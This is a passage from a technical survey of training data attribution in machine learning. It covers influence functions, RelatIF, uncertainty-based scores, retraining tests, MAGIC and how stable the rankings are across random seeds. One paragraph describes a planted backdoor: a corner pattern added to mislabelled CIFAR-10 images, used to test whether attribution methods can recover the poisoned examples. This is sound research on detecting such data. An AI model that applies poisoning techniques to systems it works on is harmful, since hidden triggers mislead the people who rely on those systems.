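Wrongly labelled examples can even appear as proponents. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) describes a network trained on handwritten digits, some with deliberately wrong labels. One of the strong proponents of an image of a 5 was a different digit mislabelled as a 5. The network fitted this example badly, so the example's gradient was large, and its label pushed the network towards the answer "5".

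### Global and local influence

To separate an example's effect on the whole model from its effect on one prediction, we can split the influence score into three factors. Let *s*ᵢ = *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ be the shift in the parameters that results from removing example *i*, without the constant factor 1/*n*. The score is the dot product of this shift with the test gradient, so:

*influence of example i = (length of g_test) × (length of sᵢ) × (cosine of the angle between them)*

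The length of *s*ᵢ measures the training example's global effect, which is how far removing it would move the model. This length is the same for every test example. The cosine measures the local effect, which is how closely the direction of that movement matches the direction of change that matters to this prediction. It is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

An example with a very long shift affects most predictions, because few test gradients are at right angles to it. An example with a short shift reaches the top of a list only if the shift's direction closely matches the test gradient. A high score can therefore mean that an example matters to this prediction in particular or to nearly all predictions. Barshan and colleagues consider the widely influential examples poor explanations, because a user who asks about very different inputs may get the same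 strange examples each time.

### Limiting the global effect

Barshan and colleagues propose relative influence, or RelatIF, which compares examples at an equal global effect. Suppose we may change the weight of one training example by any amount ε, up or down, as long as the parameters move by no more than a fixed distance δ. Which example lets us change the test loss the most? As an optimisation problem, this is:

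*choose i and ε to maximise |change in test loss|, subject to (length of the change in parameters) ≤ δ*

In the linear approximation behind influence functions, a change of ε in the weight moves the parameters by |ε| times the length of *s*ᵢ. The constraint therefore allows |ε| to be at most δ divided by that length. The test loss changes by |ε| times the size of the influence, so the largest possible change is δ × |influence| / (length of *s*ᵢ). Since δ is the same for every example, it does not affect the ranking, which leaves the first formula:

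*θ-relative influence of example i = (influence of example i) / (length of H⁻¹gᵢ)*

A large movement in the parameters may barely alter what a model predicts, so Barshan and colleagues also give a version that limits the change in predictions. It constrains the expected squared change in the loss over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. The same steps lead to:

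*ℓ-relative influence of example i = (influence of example i) / √(influence of example i on itself)*

Here the curvature comes from the Fisher information matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian for models that predict probabilities. An example's influence on itself is called its self-influence. Pruthi and colleagues point out that self-influence tends to be high for mislabelled examples, which is why it helps in finding label errors. The division therefore lowers the scores of the examples that appear so often in the raw lists.

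Both formulas rank training examples by a cosine. Dividing the three-factor product by the length of *s*ᵢ leaves the cosine times the length of the test gradient, which is the same for every training example. The ℓ version also uses a cosine, but measures lengths and angles after adjusting the gradients for curvature. If *H* is the identity matrix, both versions give the ordinary cosine between the two gradients. Heavy damping has nearly the same result, according to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), because the constant added to the curvature is much larger than the curvature itself.

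Suppose *H* is the identity matrix and there are three training examples: an outlier with gradient (10, 3) and two ordinary examples with gradients (0.2, 1) and (1, 0.1). The table gives their scores for two test examples, with gradients (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Training gradient | Influence on test (0, 1) | Cosine with test (0, 1) | Influence on test (1, 0) | Cosine with test (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
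| (10, 3), the outlier | 3.0 | 0.287 | 10.0 | 0.958 |
| (0.2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.981 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.995 |

The outlier tops both lists when examples are ranked by raw influence. Its gradient points mostly in a different direction from the first test gradient, but it is so long that even its smaller component, 3, is larger than any component of the ordinary examples' gradients. When examples are ranked by cosine, a different ordinary example tops each list. The outlier is still a close second for the test gradient (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.958 against 0.995 for the top example, so an outlier can still rank high if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the test gradient.

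RelatIF takes more computation than raw influence. Koh and Liang's shortcut finds *H*⁻¹*g*_test once per prediction, but RelatIF also requires a separate denominator for each training example, which the shortcut doesn't supply. Barshan and colleagues approximate the curvature with methods similar to K-FAC and compute all the denominators in advance, so that later queries can reuse them.

### Do the lists improve?

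To measure how often examples repeat, Barshan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the top five proponents for each of 10,000 test images. These lists have 50,000 places, but raw influence filled them with only 4,869 distinct training images, so each image appeared in about ten lists on average. The network gave the correct labels of these images a mean probability of only 0.511. With RelatIF, the lists drew on 26,430 distinct images, with a mean probability of 0.928. (The separate figures for the two formulas differ slightly from these: 26,381 images and 0.910 for the θ version, and 26,550 images and 0.920 for the ℓ version.)

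The contrast was even sharper for a logistic regression on handwritten digits. Ranking by raw influence gave 2,704 distinct images as top proponents for 10,000 test digits, with a mean probability of 0.168. Ranking by RelatIF gave more than 8,500, with a mean probability of about 0.93.

A third model, which guessed the language of a surname, correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top six proponents by raw influence were Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". They probably count as helpful because each is labelled Russian and the model fits it poorly, so training on it pushes the model strongly towards "Russian". The top six by RelatIF instead all end in "kov", as "Vasyukov" does.

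RelatIF's lists look more sensible, but that may be only because it picks similar-looking examples, which could be found without measuring influence. Barshan and colleagues checked how many of its top examples were also among the nearest neighbours by pixel distance. The share was 26% to 35% for the digits, depending on the length of the list, but only 2.6% to 5.6% for the CIFAR-10 network. RelatIF is therefore not just matching pixels, though its lists contain more near neighbours than lists ranked by raw influence.

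Scaling gradients to equal length has since become common in work on language models. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, compares gradients using cosine similarity so that long answers don't dominate. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale gradients to equal length to limit the effect of outliers, but found that this can favour very short texts.

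### What the division removes

Unlike the leave-one-out effect, RelatIF measures an example's effect on a prediction relative to its effect on the model, so an example can score well while having very little effect on anything.

In the four-point line example, the model has only one parameter, so every shift points either up or down the same line and every cosine is 1 or −1. For the test example (2, 2), RelatIF therefore gives (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) the same score, and gives the outlier that score with a minus sign. Removing (3, 3) raises the test loss by 0.592, while removing (1, 1) raises it by only 0.040, but the division has erased this difference from the scores.

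The same thing can happen in larger models. A training gradient of (0.002, 0.01) has the same cosine with any test gradient as (0.2, 1), but one hundredth of the influence. So an example that the model already fits almost perfectly could top a RelatIF list even though removing it would change almost nothing, and a mislabelled example that had a large effect on the prediction could drop off the list.

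To test how much influence RelatIF gives up in practice, Barshan and colleagues removed the top proponent of each of 100 random test digits and retrained their digit classifier.

| Method that chose the removed example | Mean rise in test loss | Mean movement of the parameters | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
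| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The examples chosen by RelatIF had about 80% as much effect on the prediction as those chosen by raw influence, and about a tenth of the effect on the rest of the model. The standard errors were between 0.002 and 0.003, so the difference in test loss could be due to chance. The average reduction in effect on the prediction was therefore small here, but the model was a logistic regression, for which influence functions are fairly accurate, and RelatIF may still have missed an important example for some of the 100 digits.

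For a large language model, scaling gradients to equal length worked better for finding influential text. Chang and colleagues repeated their one-step training test on passages from the model's full training set. The top ten passages by plain dot product raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.04%, while the top ten by cosine, which uses the scaled gradients, raised it by 1.95%. They call this kind of result "somewhat surprising", because the test doesn't limit a passage's global effect, so passages with large gradients should do well. They suggest that scaling removes noise. A large gradient magnifies both an approximate score and its errors, so for a large model, a list ranked by dot product may miss the most influential passages.

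Which list is better also depends on who is reading it. Barshan and colleagues do not claim that RelatIF is always better, and suggest that a data scientist who suspects bad data may want to see both lists. The toolbox for physicists likewise treats raw influence's emphasis on outliers as useful for judging whether a model is reliable. It is useful to know that a prediction depends heavily on one odd training example, even if that example looks like a poor explanation.

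### Credit for reducing uncertainty

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) proposes to stop surprising labels from raising an example's score. It first shows why RelatIF is less likely to select mislabelled examples. In a model with a single output, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the output. When the cosine divides by the gradient's length, the size of the error cancels and only its sign remains. For a given trained model, the label can then affect whether an example counts as helpful or harmful, but not the size of its score.

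Their own score does not use the labels at all. It measures how much more uncertain the model would be about a prediction if it had not seen certain training examples. An ordinary trained network has one fixed set of parameters and so gives no such uncertainty. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, built from the gradients of the network's outputs. In this model, the variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The score, called information loss, is:

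*information loss = ½ log (variance of the prediction without the examples / variance with them)*

For the line through four points, suppose the slope before training and the noise in *y* both have a variance of 1. After training, the variance of the slope is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of *x*²), or 1/31. Without (3, 3) it would be 1/22, so the information loss is ½ log(31/22) = 0.17. The loss is 0.36 for (4, 0), 0.07 for (2, 2) and 0.02 for (1, 1).

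The outlier comes first again, but for a different reason. A point at *x* = 4 constrains the slope most, and (4, 4), which lies on the line through the other three points, would get the same score. Information loss therefore doesn't give a point a higher score for an odd label, but it still does for an unusual input. Tailor and colleagues note that their score favours training examples the model is uncertain about, whereas the cosine gives them lower scores. Their score also has no sign, so it cannot separate proponents from opponents, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants both lists.

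One advantage is that the score applies to a whole set of examples, whereas adding up individual scores can count near-duplicates several times. Tailor and colleagues instead build a list one example at a time, accounting for the examples already on it. They also offer a faster variant, information gain, which measures how much uncertainty the chosen examples would remove if the model had trained on nothing else.

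They tested these scores on a network with a planted fault. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. Each class had its own pattern, which appeared on 50 training images. For a test image with one of the patterns, the 50 training examples ranked highest by information loss included essentially all 50 that had the same pattern. An influence function with EK-FAC found 5.8% of them, and TRAK found 0.9%, which is no better than chance.

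This is a striking failure for the two influence-based methods, but it is weaker evidence for measuring uncertainty in particular, because just comparing images by their features in the network's next-to-last layer found 98.5% of the planted images. The comparison left out RelatIF and gradient cosine, so it doesn't show whether information loss improves on the simpler remedy of dividing by length.

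Tailor and colleagues also removed the listed examples and retrained, to see how often a correct prediction became wrong. On two image datasets, removing the examples on their lists changed more predictions than removing those on the other methods' lists, although TRAK came close on CIFAR-10. On a language task, EK-FAC did best when they removed only a few examples. In all these tests they considered only training examples from the test example's own class, so the missing sign probably mattered less than it would in a search of the whole training set.

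## Would the prediction change if the listed examples were removed?

A positive score for a proponent means that removing the example is predicted to raise the test loss. Readers will probably assume that the model would also have answered differently without the listed proponents, but the loss can rise a good deal without changing the answer. In the first section's example, removing a photograph lowered the probability of the correct label from 0.80 to 0.75, so the model would still have given the same answer. Researchers have removed examples and retrained models to test both whether the loss rises and whether the answer changes.

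### Early support from small models

For simple models, such as Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits, the influence function predicts the effect of removing a training example well. Koh and Liang tested it on a digit that the model misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn.

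They also tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the same digits. Its loss was not convex, and training had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, but the predicted and real changes for the 100 most influential images still had a correlation of 0.86.

This was encouraging, but the network was tiny, and Koh and Liang did not retrain it from scratch. They started from the finished parameters and trained for 30,000 more steps without the image. This "warm start" favours the formula, which also starts from the finished parameters and estimates how removing the image would shift them. A model trained from scratch without the image could have ended up with very different parameters.

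### Failures in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on a range of networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so any mismatch could not come from approximating it. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

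They then tested image classifiers. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and found the 40 most influential training images for each. They removed these training images one at a time and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

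| Network | Digits, highest-loss image | Digits, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network in the first row is close to the one Koh and Liang used, so their result holds for that kind of network but not for larger ones. Even for the small network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training images further down the ranking. Weight decay does not reliably raise the correlation. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the highest-loss image was 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

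For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. The low correlations may be due to the retraining as much as the formula. When they trained the model for two more passes through all the data, without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead, since a group's effect should be easier to measure.

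### The question the formula answers

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that the formula accurately estimates something other than the effect of retraining. They split the gap between an influence estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts.

Three of the five parts arise because the formula and retraining measure different things. The warm-start gap arises because retraining from scratch can settle at a different minimum from retraining that continues from the finished model. The proximity gap comes from damping, the constant added to the curvature, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters. The non-convergence gap arises because most training stops before a minimum, so retraining without an example includes the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are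 errors in the calculation. Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line, and solver error comes from only approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues then define a quantity that leaves out the first three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θₛ be the parameters of the finished model, whether or not it reached a minimum. The PBRF for removing example *i* gives these parameters:

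*the θ that minimises (1/n) Σⱼ D(output of θ on example j, output of θₛ on example j) − (1/n) × (loss of θ on example i) + (λ/2) × (squared distance between θ and θₛ)*

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second pushes the model to do worse on example *i*, which undoes some of what it learned from that example. The third is the damping penalty, with strength λ. *D* is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far an output *y* is from the old output *y*ₛ:

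*D(y, yₛ) = L(y) − L(yₛ) − L′(yₛ) × (y − yₛ)*

Here *L* is the loss as a function of the output, and *L*′ is its slope. For the squared-error loss in the four-point example, *D* is ½(*y* − *yₛ*)².

We can see the non-convergence gap in that example by stopping training after one step, when the slope is 0.35. The point (1, 1) had been pulling the slope up, yet if we remove it and continue training to the minimum, the slope rises to 0.448. The rise comes from the extra training, which would have taken the slope to 0.467 with all four points. The PBRF without damping instead lowers the slope from 0.35 to 0.328, as we would expect after removing a point that pulled it up. This supports Bae and colleagues' argument that the influence function can be more informative than retraining for models that have not converged.

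To compare these quantities, they deleted random training examples one at a time from a tenth of the handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
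| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence estimates mostly track the PBRF well but have almost no relation to retraining from scratch. The test was also harder than Basu and colleagues' test, because a random training example usually has a much smaller effect than one of the 40 most influential, so noise can hide it more easily. But Bae and colleagues also found that the first three gaps made up most of the mismatch on other tasks, including regression and a small language model.

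The PBRF describes how a model that has already learned from an example would change if pushed to do worse on it. Bae and colleagues point out that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled data. But it does not show what the model would have predicted if it had never seen the example, which is what most people would take "this example is responsible" to be about.

### Influence fades as training continues

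Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, trace the problem to training runs drifting apart. They prove that the lack of convexity is less serious than it seems. If the finished model is at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, then slightly changing one example's weight creates another such point nearby, which the formula approximates. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

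Suppose two runs start from the same parameters and differ only by a small extra weight ε on some examples. Schioppa and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the parameters can get:

*distance between the runs ≤ C × ε × S × (1 + e^(2AS))*

*S* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. *C* depends on how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and *A* depends on how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. When *S* is small, the distance stays roughly proportional to ε, as the influence function assumes, but the limit grows exponentially as training continues.

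A limit like this could be far too pessimistic, so they measured the actual distance. They gave 16 training examples extra weight in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify movie reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The distance still grew exponentially in both models, even though they kept the data order and all other random choices fixed.

The influence scores lost their predictive power over a similar interval. Schioppa and colleagues took a partly trained model, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training. They did this for 32 training examples and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was lower from the start and declined steadily.

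TracIn has a related weakness. It adds up the effects of the training steps that used an example, but leaves out how removing the example from one step would change the parameters, and therefore the gradients, at every later step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied errors in methods that follow the course of training. They remedied the largest error with a version designed for AdamW, a common training algorithm, and found that the learning rate and the length of training govern the error inherent in the method.

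Schioppa and colleagues conclude that a score can predict the effect of a few more training steps, and they use this to correct a model's errors. When a model gets a test example wrong, the proponents of the wrong answer are the training examples that most support the error. One correction method changes the labels of the top 50 proponents to the right answer for the test example, then trains for up to 50 more steps with extra weight on them. Another trains on the top 50 opponents with their labels unchanged. As a baseline, they relabelled random training examples whose label matched the model's wrong answer.

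With BERT, both methods corrected many more errors than the baseline. With the ResNet, relabelling proponents raised the success rate by only 2% on average, and training on opponents did not work well. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an example that opposes the wrong answer does not necessarily support the right one. Only 54% of the opponents had the right label.

The BERT result is good evidence that influence scores can find examples that affect a prediction when the model trains on them again. It does not show that those examples caused the original error. The relabelling may fix the prediction even when it replaces correct labels with false ones.

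### When two examples do the same job

Even perfect retraining can give a misleading answer if we remove only one example at a time. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the most similar stored example. Suppose the two stored photographs most similar to a test photograph are identical copies labelled "fish", and the next most similar is labelled "dog". If we remove either copy, the prediction is still "fish" because the other copy remains, but if we remove both, it changes to "dog".

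Every example in this training set has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero, including the two copies that decide the answer. Ranking the examples by these effects would therefore leave them all tied, even if the effects were measured without error.

Real training sets rarely produce such a clean case, but when one example is removed, similar ones can still compensate for it. In the four-point example, removing (2, 2) raises the test loss at (2, 2) by 0.189, and removing (3, 3) raises it by 0.592, for a total of 0.781. Removing both raises it by 1.203, because only (1, 1) is left to counter the outlier's downward pull on the line. The influence function predicts increases of 0.152 and 0.341 for the single removals, and its prediction for the pair is their sum, 0.493.

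Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for such interactions. Let δ be the total shift in the parameters that the influence function predicts for removing a group, and let *H*_test be the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss. Their estimate is:

*effect of removing the group ≈ (sum of the individual influences) + ½ δᵀ H_test δ*

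Because δ is a sum over the group's members, the second term contains a contribution from every pair. The contribution is positive when both members of the pair shift the parameters in ways that affect the test loss similarly. Heo and colleagues show that, in logistic regression, two similar examples tend to be redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, since differently labeled examples together mark the boundary between the classes.

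For the pair (2, 2) and (3, 3), the correction raises the prediction from 0.493 to 0.600, still only half of the real effect. The correction accounts for the curvature of the test loss but keeps the influence function's estimate of the parameter shift. That estimate puts the fall in the slope at 0.231, when the real fall is 0.408. The tiny dataset again exaggerates the errors. On six combinations of datasets and models, from logistic regression to a small ResNet, Heo and colleagues' estimates tracked the effects of removing groups substantially better than plain sums did.

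Redundancy can also lower the ranking of the documents that taught the model a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. For a fact with *N* documents, they measured what share of those documents ranked in the top *N*. In one task, with a single document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%.

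Any one of the 50 documents may be unnecessary, so a small leave-one-out effect could be correct for each. They should still rank above documents about other facts, but most of TRAK's top 50 were unrelated. Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence is in a few tokens, while the standard methods average over the whole document. The model may also predict those tokens so confidently that their gradients are almost zero. Using a loss that avoids this and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

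### How many examples must go before the answer flips?

To test the stronger claim, that the answer depends on the listed examples, we can look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip it. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) did this for logistic regression on text with two possible labels in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. Their simpler method ranks training examples by their estimated effect on the predicted probability, then adds up these effects until the total is large enough to change the answer. A second method approximates the model without the chosen examples, recalculates the effects, and looks for a smaller set within the first. They then removed the final set and retrained the model to check whether the prediction flipped.

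The table shows results for the second method on models that represent a text by the words it contains. Both percentages are shares of all test examples, but the average set size includes only the test examples for which the method found a set.

| Task | Training examples | Method found a set | Retraining flipped the answer | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 78% | 78% | 151 |
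| Essay grades | 11,678 | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotion | 9,025 | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 99% | 91% | 177 |

When the method found a set of training examples to remove, retraining without them usually flipped the prediction, as we would expect for a model on which influence functions are accurate. The method was less reliable on features from BERT. For tweets, it found a set for 90% of test examples, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%. For most essays it found no set, though one may still exist.

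Sometimes removing a single training example was enough to change the prediction. The model wrongly classified a favourable review of a film with a "sex drugs and show tunes plot" as negative. Removing one unfavourable training review, which mentioned a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have corrected the error. The two reviews share little beyond some vocabulary. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets of training examples to contest a decision, for instance when an automated grader marks down an essay because of one irrelevant training essay.

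A small set shows that a prediction is fragile, sometimes even when the model is confident. But the examples in it may be good data, and several different sets may each be enough to flip the prediction. Someone defending the grade could then argue that the contested essay was only one of many that supported it.

For neural networks, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used retraining instead of the influence formula. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear model for each test image. This "datamodel" uses the list of training images a network saw to predict how strongly it will favour the correct label, and each training image's weight in the model serves as its score. This takes far more computation than an influence function, but the predictions are much more accurate. When they removed sets of 10 to 1,280 training images from CIFAR-10,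 many of them chosen for their high scores under various methods, the predicted and real effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. On a dataset of satellite images, the correlation was 0.94.

They used the datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image on average. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough, and for 20%, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300 test images. These set sizes are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. With the best of the other methods they tried, getting 20% of the test images misclassified seemed to require removing more than 600 training images for each one.

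Many predictions therefore depend on a small part of the data, though usually on far more than five or ten examples. Removing every example on a short list can leave the prediction unchanged, even when the list correctly identifies the examples that matter most. Changing labels has a stronger effect than removing examples. Mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test set.

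### What exact scores change

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, removes much of the approximation error described above, though only for one run. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, its predictions had the right size as well as the right order. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by a factor of at least ten, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them together. A reader can therefore take a MAGIC score as an estimate of how much the loss would change, at least in the settings they tested.

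Those tests removed random subsets of at least 1% of the training data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. They show that sums of many scores are accurate, but they are less direct evidence about removing the ten examples at the top of a list, which have unusually extreme scores.

One MAGIC calculation yields a prediction for every possible subset, because the method predicts the effect of removing a set by adding its members' scores. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends this approach to many test examples at once, which would reduce the need for a separate backward pass for each. But it still adds the scores, so redundancy remains a problem. For the two copies of the fish photograph, the exact slope is zero for each copy, so the predicted effect of removing both is also zero.

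Long training runs pose another problem. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then checked MAGIC's scores by removing data and retraining. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over 30,518 steps, 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can represent, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient prevented the overflow, but the rank correlations between predicted and real losses in two runs were 0.22 and 0.17, which are not distinguishable from chance.

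The scores worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained for 100 more steps from each, and scored only the data in those steps. The median correlation was at least 0.86 for all four stretches and at least 0.99 for three of them. With the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when they extended a stretch to 400 steps, though they also changed the batch size. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence fades. It also limits what we can infer about full pretraining from the nearly perfect results in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests.

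Accurate scores for individual examples can also fail to show how much the model depends on a whole type of data. The arithmetic came in four formats, including worked examples and isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176". Over the short stretches of training, worked examples were heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful texts, and their average score was close to zero. Lee and colleagues then removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, which began when the model could solve 17 of 200 test problems. The model ended up solving none of them, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data instead.

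## Does the list survive another training run, another method or an interested party?

Because training is partly random, a list of proponents may reflect the accidents of one run as well as the data.

### A new seed, a new list

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much the lists change. They trained small convolutional networks on two easy tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and As from Bs, with 800 to 1,000 training images and 200 test images for each. They then changed the initial parameters (through the random seed), the order of the training data, or the batch size, one at a time. For each test image, they scored all the training images under both versions of the network and compared the scores.

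The table gives two of their measures for the digits: the rank correlation over all training images, and the share of images in the top tenth of one ranking that were also in the top tenth of the other. Two random rankings would have a correlation of about zero and an overlap of about 10%.

| Method | Correlation, new initial parameters | Overlap, new initial parameters | Correlation, new data order | Overlap, new data order |
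|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.69 | 55% | 0.43 | 19% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% | 0.98 | 84% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% | 0.77 | 82% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

Changing the batch size had similar effects. The leave-one-out scores come from real retraining, so poor approximation can't explain why they are unstable. The tasks may be part of the reason, because the networks were 95% to 100% accurate. Removing one image probably changed very little, which would leave mostly noise to rank.

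The more stable methods also look more consistent over the whole ranking than at the top, and a reader sees only the top, usually five or ten images. Representer points had a correlation of 0.91 between networks with different initial parameters, but almost 40% of the top images changed.

The step-by-step version of TracIn is especially sensitive to the order of the data. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, swapping only the first two images of a 1 between runs. One of these images scored high when it came first and much lower when it came second. Presumably, the network learned most of what it needed about 1s from whichever image came first.

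### Is one example's effect larger than the noise?

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats the effect of removing an example as a random quantity with an average and a spread. If the spread is larger than the typical size of the effect, one can learn little about the example from a single retraining.

To measure both, they used two training sets small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. One had 150 handwritten digits, and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 images. For every example, they collected 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it. Each group of 50 came from the last five checkpoints of ten training runs. They then tested whether the example's average effect on each test image differed from zero. This test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least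 this large if the example had none. Researchers usually call an effect significant only if its p-value is below 0.05.

When the initial parameters varied between runs, the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.487. So for the small digit network, most effects could be distinguished from noise as long as every run started from the same parameters. This did not hold for larger models. With only the batches varying, the average on the digits rose to 0.370 for a network with one more layer and to 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger image model.

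Most of the experiments had some low-noise pairs, but these were rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attributions only for such pairs. Finding them requires repeated training, which few users of a large model can do. The spread of the estimated scores between runs might help identify them with less computation, because for most methods it correlated well with the spread of the real effects. But the p-values of the estimates did not correlate well with those of the real effects, so the estimates often identified different pairs as reliable.

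Chance also affects attribution when a language model learns by reinforcement from text it generates during training. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), three runs with identical settings produced the same behaviour at strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. Two scores, one based on the gradient's direction and the other on its size, were each better than chance in two of the three runs, but not the same two. For one saved model, generating a fresh batch of text reversed the conclusion about the direction score, whose accuracy at telling the texts apart fell from 0.624 to 0.526, where 0.5 is chance.

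### This model or the training procedure?

Whether such instability is a defect depends on what the list should explain. If it should explain why a particular model answered "fish", two different lists could both be correct, each for its own model, because two runs can reach the same answer in different ways, as the SVM and Inception did with the test fish. But a list that should explain why training on this data tends to produce models that answer "fish" shouldn't depend on the seed. If it does, it is at best one noisy sample.

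Ilyas and Engstrom express the difference by splitting the error of any method that predicts the result of retraining:

*expected squared error = (prediction − average result over runs)² + variance of the result between runs*

Suppose retraining without one photograph gives an average test loss of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. A method that correctly predicts the average will still typically be wrong by about 0.10 for any one run. Using the data better cannot remove this error, because the data is the same in every run.

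MAGIC removes the second term by fixing every random choice, so its scores may differ from seed to seed and still be accurate for each model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the scores over many seeds would answer the question about the training procedure.

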